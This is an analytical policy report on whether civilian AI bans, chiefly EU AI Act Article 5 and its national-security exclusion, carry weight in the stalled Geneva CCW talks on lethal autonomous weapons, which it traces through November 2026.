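# The Autonomous Weapons Talks as a Test of Whether AI Prohibitions Hold When National Security Is at Stake

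## What is being tested, and what would count as a result

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Since 2014 states have discussed in Geneva whether to prohibit or restrict such weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They have not agreed on binding rules, and in November 2026 they gave their expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument of undecided legal force. Meanwhile, the European Union and some other jurisdictions banned certain civilian uses of AI. Campaigners now argue that governments can build on these bans to prohibit the most dangerous abilities of advanced AI systems. The weapons talks offer some evidence on whether that is realistic, because states there are considering an AI prohibition in a field where many of them think their security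 is at stake.

### The treaty and the weapons

UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, says the CCW is meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unjustifiable suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions. Its prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. Any party may propose a further protocol on a conventional weapon that these five do not cover, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have wanted one on those weapons. States join each protocol separately, so a new one would bind only the states that chose to join it. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (UNODA, 2025) lists 128 parties to the convention in March 2025 and 111 to the protocol on blinding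 lasers.

The parties hold a Review Conference about every five years. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, held three from 2014 to 2016, and at the 2016 Review Conference decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to every party. The group drafts texts and makes recommendations, and the parties decide whether to adopt them. By practice, the parties act only when nobody objects, so one state out of 128 can stop a text that all the others want. This consensus rule makes bans difficult but not impossible. In 1995 the parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers before anyone had used such a weapon.

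One example of an autonomous weapon would be an armed drone that circles over a stretch of front line for several hours, after its crew has loaded the radar and heat signature of one type of air-defence vehicle. When its sensor readings match that signature, the drone dives and explodes without anyone approving the particular strike. It fits the working definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the expert group's chair revised from 2024 to 2026, because its warhead, sensors and software can together identify, select and engage a target on their own. The case would look different if officers had picked out one particular formation of vehicles and sent the drone against it. In a United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, the chair distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by personnel from a class of targets within which the system chooses, and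 a weapon that chooses within a class still meets the definition.

### Banning a use and banning a capability

A civilian AI prohibition is a legal ban on some use of AI outside the military. The best-known examples are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, lists EU bans on subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, public social scoring (rating people by their conduct or traits and treating them accordingly) and certain kinds of real-time biometric identification. Such rules restrain whoever deploys a system, so the offence is using software to score citizens, not the software's ability to do so.

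A frontier capability ban would forbid anyone to build or run an AI system with specified dangerous abilities, whatever its intended use. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), lists autonomous replication or improvement first.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed treaty of this sort. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The draft uses training compute as a proxy for ability because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. The limit is low, since by the paper's figures DeepSeek-R1,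 a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much compute to train. The draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence and forbids concentrations of computing power above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

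Existing law is a long way from this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. It identifies 127 prohibitions bearing on general-purpose AI, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans, and none of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. These counts are crude, because a line in an ethics guideline counts the same as an article in a statute, but the lean towards uses is too large for that to explain.

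Autonomous weapons don't fit neatly into either category. Campaigners usually list them as a use to forbid, while the expert group defines them by what the system can do. A ban on them, like a ban on frontier capabilities but unlike one on social scoring, would achieve little unless it restrained the state's own military and security agencies. For example, a cap on training runs that exempted military laboratories would not cover some of the developers with the strongest motive to exceed it.

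### The precedent argument and the doubt about it

The precedent argument is that enacted bans on AI uses make later bans on frontier AI capabilities easier to obtain. Its clearest advocates run the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025 and asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. They cite as precedents the EU's tier of "unacceptable risk", the Council of Europe's AI convention and a 2021 UNESCO recommendation in which 193 member states called for prohibiting social scoring and mass surveillance, and they want a binding framework that builds on these. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil-society group, also sees broad agreement already on the need for red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulative systems.

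Domestic bans could plausibly help bring about international limits. A legislature that bans an AI practice shows that lawyers can define it precisely enough to penalise it, and diplomats can borrow the wording. A government that forbids a practice at home also has to explain why it resists limits abroad. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), experts at a closed meeting on red lines in London in December 2025 broadly preferred this gradual route to waiting for an ambitious treaty. They thought that model laws and coordinated enforcement could make red lines more politically viable over time. Euronews (2025) reported that signatories of the Global Call welcome the EU's law but warn that a patchwork of national and EU rules cannot regulate a technology that crosses borders.

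Weapons diplomats reasoned in much the same way long before AI. In the preamble of the CCW (reproduced on RESDAL's website), the parties say they believe that good results on particular conventional weapons "may facilitate the main talks on disarmament".

It is unclear how much anyone can infer from a state's acceptance of a rule that requires little sacrifice. A European government that never planned to score its citizens gives up very little by banning the practice. Its consent shows that it disapproves of social scoring, but not that it would keep to a similar rule when a rival might gain a military lead by breaking it. Norms that states accept when little security is at stake may not restrain them when the stakes are higher. The experts in London recognized this problem. They named national security exemptions among the hurdles to any ban on loss-of-control risks (AI systems that people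 can no longer oversee or shut down), and expected governments and companies to cite the race against China and settle for superficial human oversight. On military red lines, they thought that rivalry rewards speed and capability over restraint.

An advocate can reply that weapons are an unfairly hard comparison, because an autonomous drone helps the army that owns it, whereas an AI that escapes control helps nobody. The Global Call rests its case partly on this shared interest in avoiding disaster. It also cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which hostile powers negotiated during the Cold War. This is a fair point about frontier bans in general, and it means they could still succeed if the Geneva talks fail. It gives less support to the argument from precedent, because the two treaties show that rivals can agree on security when they see a reason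 to, but not whether a ban on social scoring gives them such a reason.

### Three meanings of "carrying weight"

In the simplest, legal sense, a civilian ban would carry weight in security matters if it bound an army or an intelligence service as it binds a company. A statute whose prohibitions covered those bodies would be evidence of this, and a court ruling that applied the ban to one of them would be stronger evidence. A clause excluding defence or national security would be evidence against it. The EU's AI Act has such a clause, and Schwab and colleagues found comparable ones so often that they left the whole domain out of their mapping. But the precedent argument does not require an EU regulation to apply on the battlefield, so an exclusion weakens it only indirectly, by showing that legislators chose to keep the precedent out of security matters when they wrote it.

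Civilian bans might instead change what governments argue and vote for. This meaning is closest to the precedent argument, which is about how easily negotiators can obtain a later ban. The best evidence would be a government that opposed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, banned some civilian AI uses at home, and then supported the instrument, while similar governments without such bans did not change position. Delegates citing their domestic bans in Geneva, or wording from a civilian statute in a draft protocol, would also be evidence. Unchanged positions would count against this effect, as would a government that enforced AI bans at home while working to weaken the weapons text.

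An overlap between the states with civilian AI bans and the states that want a weapons treaty would prove little, because governments that favor regulation may well do both without either policy causing the other. A country can also vote for a non-binding resolution without changing its arsenal, so its support for an agreement that would bind it is better evidence.

The third possibility is that armed forces behave differently. Evidence for this would be a military that cancelled a system, or kept a human approval step it had planned to drop, and gave the norm as its reason. A supplier that refused a contract for the same reason would be weaker evidence, since the customer may go elsewhere. Continued purchase and use of weapons that choose their own targets would count against any such effect, especially in states that have civilian AI bans. An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees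 text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), noted that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and apply force to them. Restraint is harder to interpret than use, because armies publish little about what they decide not to build, and a commander may keep a person in charge simply because the software is unreliable.

These effects can occur separately. A government can vote for a treaty in New York while its army buys drones the treaty would ban, and an army can forgo a weapon that no law forbids.

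### The limits of the test

The weapons talks began in 2014, but the EU adopted its AI bans only in 2024 and applied them from February 2025. The expert group's first session after that opened on 3 March 2025, so any influence the bans had on the talks must appear in about the last two years. The main positions were already old by then. Digital Watch records that the group had four options before it in 2018: a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, and no new legal measures. The group's draft of 8 November 2024 already contained a prohibition on employing autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, three months before the EU's bans applied. A state that backed a weapons ban in 2018 and still backed it in 2026 is therefore no evidence for the precedent argument.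 UNESCO's recommendation is older than the EU's bans, dating from 2021, but it is not binding. Two years is also a short time in arms diplomacy, so a slower effect could still appear.

The consensus rule also distorts the outcome, because it lets a few states block a widely held norm. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Midway through the Review Conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, by the campaigners' own count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference still ended without a mandate to negotiate one because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).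 The rule can also make a norm look stronger than it is. The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair says in a United Nations transcript, but the lack of objections may have meant only that the text required little of any state.

For this reason the final decision is weaker evidence than the positions states took before it. Russia and the United States, which ThePrint named in March 2026 among the opponents of new binding rules, are not EU members and never enacted the EU's bans. Their refusal shows that the European example did not persuade them, which is a problem for anyone who needs both powers in a frontier treaty. But it does not show how the bans affected the governments that adopted them.

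The test also lacks a counterfactual, because nobody can observe how the talks would have gone if no jurisdiction had banned any civilian use of AI. Researchers can compare a state's position before and after its own ban, or compare states that have such bans with similar states that do not. But the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza and a change of administration in Washington overlapped with the arrival of the EU bans, and any of these could have changed a delegation's position more than a rule about social scoring did. Survey experiments can isolate the effect of the security stakes by varying them at random, but they test members of the public, not delegations with instructions from their governments. If a government reversed its position and gave its domestic ban as the reason, that would still be valuable evidence. Silence about a ban is weaker evidence, but it becomes stronger with each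 session in which a government could have cited its own ban and did not.

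## Where civilian AI prohibitions stop: the national security exclusions

The EU AI Act's bans are the most detailed of the precedents that campaigners cite, but they do not bind armies or intelligence services. They do bind the police, and the bargaining over police powers is better evidence than the military exclusion alone of how governments treat an AI ban that limits their own coercive tools.

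### What the AI Act bans, and for whom

Article 5 now contains ten prohibitions, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Eight of them have applied since 2 February 2025:

- manipulating people into decisions that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation to the same effect
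- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- real-time remote biometric identification (in practice mostly live face recognition) by police in public places

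In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia.

The bans cover public bodies as well as companies. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which interpret Article 5 but do not bind the courts, give the example of a public authority that develops its own scoring software to predict fraud among people who receive household allowances. The Act covers the authority because it puts the system into service, as a commercial supplier would. A year after the bans took effect, no regulator had announced any enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

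Article 2(3) of the Act leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched and excludes AI systems marketed, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose and applies to any type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself.

The word "exclusively" mostly restricts sellers. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles in the Council of the EU's text of the Act, covers systems that move between military and civilian use. If an army lends a surveillance drone to the police for a football match, the drone's software comes under the Act for that match, and the police must make sure it complies. A company that sells one product to both the police and an intelligence service also has to comply. But the intelligence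 service can then use that product for national security without following the Act, and an army can put a purely civilian product, modified or not, in a weapon. It is less clear who decides where civilian use ends. Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* raises this question and notes that Europe's defence industry is already developing and deploying AI under the exclusion.

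### How national security entered the text

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. Even this worried the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society group, which asked in a briefing whether "military" would also cover peacekeeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism on their own territory (ECNL, 2022).

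The pressure to go further came from national governments. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes, the French representative said on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted it to cover any authority acting for national security, not just the armed forces. At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position. An unnamed source in the European Parliament called this one of the toughest battles of the negotiation and said that Parliament lost it. Much of this account rests on leaks and anonymous participants, and the French government did not respond to the journalists,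 but the final clause is what France had asked for.

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 cites this article to justify excluding both national security and defence. For national security, it also cites the operational needs of the services and the national rules that already govern them. For defence, it adds that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

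Article 4(2) explains only part of the clause, because the EU's Court of Justice had already read national security more narrowly. In Privacy International (C-623/17), one of two cases the Court decided on 6 October 2020, British law allowed ministers to order telecommunications companies to pass their customers' data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. Britain argued that this was a national security matter and therefore outside EU law. The Court held that a state does not escape EU law merely because it acts to protect national security, and that EU law forbade the indiscriminate transfer.

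La Quadrature du Net (C-511/18 and joined cases) concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies retain communications data on practically everyone. The Court was more permissive here, allowing governments to order general retention while they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, provided that the order is limited in time and a court or independent body can review it. Fighting crime, even serious crime, does not justify such an order. The case also covered automated analysis of the data to detect terrorist threats, which is about as close as either ruling comes to AI. The Court required a person to re-examine any positive result before the authorities acted against someone.

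Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, reads the Court of Justice's ruling in *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national security exception to purely governmental activity. On this reading, EU law applies once a state compels private companies to take part in a field that EU law covers. She describes the AI Act's clause as the member states' response to the ruling. They first tried an almost identical text in a 2021 draft regulation on electronic privacy, where it covered private firms as well as public bodies. In her view, the AI Act's version arguably conflicts with the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act.

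I think this conclusion is only half right.

In both rulings, the Court held that governments could not narrow existing privacy law by invoking national security. It did not hold that every new EU law must have the same scope. A state that relies on Article 2(3) is applying the Act as the legislature wrote it, so a judge could accept that reliance without departing from either ruling.

The rulings do limit what a government can call national security. The European Commission bases its guidelines on the Court's definition, which covers threats capable of seriously destabilising a country, such as terrorism, and notes that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it. Vogiatzoglou argues that, under the rulings, EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when an intelligence service trains or runs an AI system on data that private companies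 had to hand over, even though the AI Act does not. These limits do little to restrict weapons, because neither case concerned armed forces and an army that gathers images with its own sensors doesn't need to compel companies to provide them.

### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. For AI activities that protect its national security interests, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" (quoted in SecurityWeek), so a government may still choose to apply it to its intelligence services.

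The Council of Europe's official commentary attaches conditions to the national security option. Security activities must still comply with international law, and any that interfere with human rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The convention still covers ordinary policing when no national security interest is at stake, and dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security. The defence exemption comes from the organisation's founding statute, which puts national defence outside its remit. International law continues to cover military AI, according to the commentary.

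Critics wanted the convention to follow the European Convention on Human Rights, the organisation's central treaty, which has no such exclusion. ECNL (2023) pointed out that the older treaty explicitly deals with national security. It lets states restrict certain rights for security reasons, and judges then examine whether the restriction was justified. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the new clause a "blanket exemption" from the convention's scope. The European Commission (2025) answered this kind of criticism when it proposed that the EU join, stressing that excluded activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions.

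The convention is also a weaker precedent than its prominence suggests. It prohibits no AI practice and only requires parties to assess whether certain uses need a ban or moratorium. Eunews (2024) reported that the United States, Britain and Israel were among the first signatories, and Albania became the twenty-first in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). But the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, to enter into force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only one, by the EU, which is not a member state. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private actors through the AI Act, which has the same exclusions.

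The UN General Assembly drew a similar line. Its first general resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024, covers only systems "in the non-military domain". It calls on states to stop using any such system that they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but it is not binding. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both also limited to civilian AI, with dialogue meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly addresses military AI in separate resolutions. One from December 2024 affirms that international law applies to military AI but does not prohibit any system.

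### One face-recognition program, three users

Suppose a company in an EU country sells software that compares faces in live video against a watch list and raises an alert when it finds a match.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids the police from using live facial recognition on cameras in a railway station unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes: to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism; or to locate a suspect in a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must also permit the practice. The police may look only for specific individuals, and they need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if approval is refused they must stop at once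 and discard the results. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and notify regulators of each use. No one may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because the software found a match.

In 2025 Hungary criminalised participation in Pride events and allowed live face recognition against protesters, which may directly breach Article 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. ECNL and two other civil-society groups urged the Commission to hold Hungary accountable under EU law. Hungary had not invoked national security at the time of the article, but critics feared it easily could. Under the Court's definition, it would have trouble justifying a national security claim over a peaceful march.

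An intelligence service might run the same program on the same cameras to learn whom a suspected foreign agent meets. The European Commission's guidelines place a very similar example outside the AI Act, even if a private operator does the work for the service, so the conditions that bind the police do not apply. The European Convention on Human Rights still requires the surveillance to have a legal basis and be proportionate. If the service obliges a private railway company to hand over its footage, EU data protection law probably applies as well, on Vogiatzoglou's reading. It probably does not apply if the service installs and runs its own cameras.

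Finally, an army puts the program in an armed drone, together with a list of enemy commanders, and the drone attacks when it finds a match. The AI Act and the UN's civilian resolutions do not cover this use, and neither would the Council of Europe's convention, even if it were in force. International humanitarian law (IHL) does apply. The army may attack only lawful targets, must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and must take precautions. IHL also forbids attacking a person who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but a match can show only who the person is. Human rights law may also protect the person's right to life. But no rule specific to AI requires someone to check the match before the drone fires, whereas the police in the station could not have fined anyone based on a match alone.

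Under the expert group chair's distinction, the drone might also fall outside the weapons ban under discussion in Geneva, because officers chose the commanders on this list. A drone that attacked anyone who looked like a fighter would fit the definition more clearly. Article 5 forbids civilian software that infers a person's religion or political opinions from biometric data. The Act does not forbid weapons that do this, although under IHL such an inference would not count as proof that someone is a lawful target.

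Article 5 would apply again if the police flew the same armed drone over a public square to find a suspect. The Act's protection depends on the purpose of the operation, not on how badly the software could hurt someone.

### Do the exclusions make the bans weightless?

A sceptic can argue that these texts are enough to show that AI prohibitions do not hold when national security is at stake, because governments wrote an exclusion wherever a ban might have reached their armed forces or spies. France's instructions fit this reading well.

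The exclusions are usually defended as a division of legal powers, which explains some of them better than others. According to the EU Monitor's copy of an EU decision on the convention, national security is each member state's sole responsibility under Article 4(2), so neither the convention nor the AI Act covers it. This explains well why the EU did not legislate on weapons, and the Council of Europe's statute explains equally well why that body did not address defence. But the Council of Europe already supervises a human rights treaty that applies to national security, so its powers did not require it to let states leave security out of the AI convention. The General Assembly debates weapons every year and could have adopted one resolution covering both civilian and military AI. Its decision to separate them was political, perhaps because a civilian text was easier to agree on.

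Police powers offer a clearer comparison because the EU could legislate on them. According to the Commission's guidelines, the rules on police use of biometric identification rest on the EU's competence over data protection. Governments accepted those rules but fought for exceptions. Maggiore and colleagues report that in late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed to expand the list of crimes for which police could use live face recognition, and Greece demanded that prisons and border zones be exempt from any ban. A month earlier, Spain's ambassador had defended predictive policing as an important tool. The final ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and education, but not police interviews or border checks.

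The EU had the power to ban AI tools that governments wanted, and it adopted a ban with exceptions that require judicial approval. The ban imposes some limits, but it is weaker than the one campaigners want for autonomous weapons. Police forces, unlike militaries, also do not have to worry that a rival army might ignore the same rule.

A use of AI that is excluded from the Act may still be illegal under other laws. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed, expects the Act's exceptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussels, was less reassured because oversight usually begins only after a violation and the people affected often cannot complain. Vogiatzoglou suspects that the clause may matter more as a show of power than in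 practice, because few companies will find it profitable to build separate products for security services alone. That may be true of surveillance software, but it is less persuasive for weapons, which companies already build for military customers.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 and added the two new bans to Article 5, but left Article 2(3) unchanged. This is weak evidence that legislators chose again to keep the national security exclusion, since the law's main purpose was to simplify compliance. A recital on the new bans is more informative for anyone who hopes to extend them to frontier capabilities. It says that the prohibition should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images, but that they must put safeguards on systems that could foreseeably produce the forbidden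 material. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so even its newest prohibitions do not restrict what a laboratory may build.

The Act explicitly defers to international law on lethal force. Governments that take this justification for the exclusion seriously have a reason to want that law to include specific rules on autonomous weapons. Their votes on the subject, which a later section examines, are a fairer test of their intentions than the exclusion is. They have spent more time trying to write such rules in the CCW than in any other forum.

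## The Geneva negotiations from 2014 to November 2026

For most of the time since 2014, states let their experts in Geneva discuss autonomous weapons but not write rules for them. According to Digital Watch, states started the process in 2013 by agreeing only to hold an informal meeting "to discuss the questions" the technology raised. The expert group that took over after 2016 first produced eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Two of them are that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people stay responsible for decisions to use them, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not binding, and they were easy to accept because governments that wanted a treaty could agree with them as readily as those that thought existing law was enough.

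At the Review Conference of December 2021, the parties gave the group ten more days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reprinted in United Nations, 2022). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which had wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, called the decision ambiguous and "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same draft. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had three years for this, longer than the group had ever had. In a speech in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution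 79/62*, he noted that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a binding instrument, preferably before the end of 2025, but added that this went beyond his mandate.

On 4 September 2026, the last scheduled day of the talks, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition still made diplomats doubt an agreement. The group adopted a report by consensus overnight, after American and Russian delegates had removed several safeguards from the draft, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The adopted report describes what makes a weapon a lethal autonomous weapons system, affirms that international humanitarian law applies,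 and requires control and human judgement. It also lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

It does not call for a treaty. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next, which left the main question for November.

### What governments said they wanted

Delegates met the following week to prepare for the conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of one morning of that meeting, contains statements by most of the governments relevant to this report.

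Russia opposed new rules most openly. Its delegate said that international law already covers weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. He added that these weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons, but it wants each state to decide how. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

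Russia and the treaty's supporters disagree mainly on the last two points. Suppose two armies buy the same attack drone. One requires an operator to watch the drone's video feed and call off a strike if civilians appear. In the other, a commander sets an area and a time limit, and nobody watches after launch. Both armies can say they exercise human control and comply with IHL. If each state decides for itself what control means, there is no common rule for judging either of them wrong. Austria's delegate had this problem in mind when asking for legal clarity and warning against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

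In its statement that morning, the United States praised the group's report and did not reject a binding instrument, but it asked for more time, especially to work out how existing rules of IHL apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It suggested a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. By November it was clearer that the United States largely wanted to leave controls to individual states acting in line with IHL, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) summarises.

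India asked for enough time to continue "in a structured and systematic manner". It did not want future rules to hold back legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and it said that states "inhabit different security realities". Israel said it was ready for more discussion and stressed that the report did not settle the legal nature of its contents. China made a brief, largely noncommittal statement, supporting the development of rules for new technologies within the CCW and hoping for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

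None of these governments said it needed autonomous weapons too much to give them up. India and Russia came closest, India by mentioning security realities and Russia by praising the weapons' advantages. Otherwise the governments argued about law and timing, as they usually do in public meetings on humanitarian law. Their statements are therefore better evidence of what they opposed than of why they opposed it.

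Supporters of a treaty argued mainly that more discussion would not settle anything. Austria said that another mandate to deliberate would leave the open issues unresolved. The ICRC's delegate stressed that the old mandate was finished and wanted negotiators to settle the remaining disputes, including those over bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots argued that the matter was urgent because armies were already using the technology. Several of the treaty's supporters, including Mexico and Brazil, regretted what the September report had lost but still thought it was a sufficient basis for negotiation.

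Pakistan stands out in this camp because its security rivalry is as serious as any in the CCW. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a Pakistani paper on the elements of an international legal instrument. In November 2025 Pakistan joined Austria, France, Germany and forty others in a joint paper published by the United Nations (2025). India, its rival, faces much the same threats but asked for more deliberation. One plausible explanation is that Pakistan expects India to be able to afford more and better autonomous weapons, in which case a ban would serve Pakistan's security as well as its principles. A government with a great deal at stake may support a prohibition if it constrains a rival more.

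Apart from the Dutch chair, the only EU governments to speak that morning were Austria, France, Italy, Spain, Germany and Ireland. None of them mentioned the AI Act or any other ban on civilian AI, even though Austria and Ireland were arguing for new rules and could have cited a recent European example. An influential precedent might have come up on such an occasion, but each government spoke for only a few minutes on a narrow agenda item, so the omission doesn't prove much.

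### The proposals for a new mandate

The most ambitious proposal came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they wanted the expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year. The seven states named no specific prohibitions and proposed to build on the elements from September.

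On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on new weapons, circulated a version with a slower timetable. According to Løvold, it provided for 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Closed consultations on it began five days later.

Other governments were willing to negotiate without first settling whether the result would be binding. Norway, for example, wanted the talks to aim for a binding instrument but also allow for practical guidelines, and Switzerland was open to a mix of legal and political commitments. France preferred a mandate to negotiate but said it would work towards any mandate that could get consensus. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed setting any timetable for a binding instrument, according to the Guardian's report of 6 November, which Bot Mutiny summarises.

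The United States may have objected to a timetable partly because the work was difficult. The September report left out several technical matters, such as limits on a system's ability to change its own mission settings, and the United States could reasonably say that these needed specialists and time. But talks without a deadline would have let armies keep buying and using autonomous weapons with no treaty expected soon. Norway replied that negotiators could consult specialists during the talks, as they had when negotiating on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s.

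### The conference in November

A dispute about who could speak nearly stopped the conference before it began. Organisations such as the EU, the ICRC and campaign groups are not parties to the CCW, but by long practice they attend as observers and may speak. Russia wanted to confine them to a slot at the end of the day, require them to speak "in a non-politicised manner", and end the whole slot if any state complained. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that Russia was aiming at the EU, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Ireland, then holding the presidency of the Council of the EU, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to the conditions.

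The same dispute had disrupted earlier meetings. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how the parties held their November 2024 annual meeting informally because Russia would accept the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers. The next annual meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. In the week before the 2026 Review Conference, two meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting an agenda, again because of observers. Since neither of those two meetings was considering an AI treaty, Russia's objection is poor evidence of its views on autonomous weapons, although it took up time the treaty's supporters needed.

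On Monday, 16 November, Russia also blocked the Review Conference's agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties eventually discussed the substance, much of it in private. On Tuesday Pakistan told the conference that its decision on autonomous weapons would make or break the convention's credibility, and a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028.

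Løvold has published the most detailed account of how that proposal lost its content:

| When | What the draft mandate provided for |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
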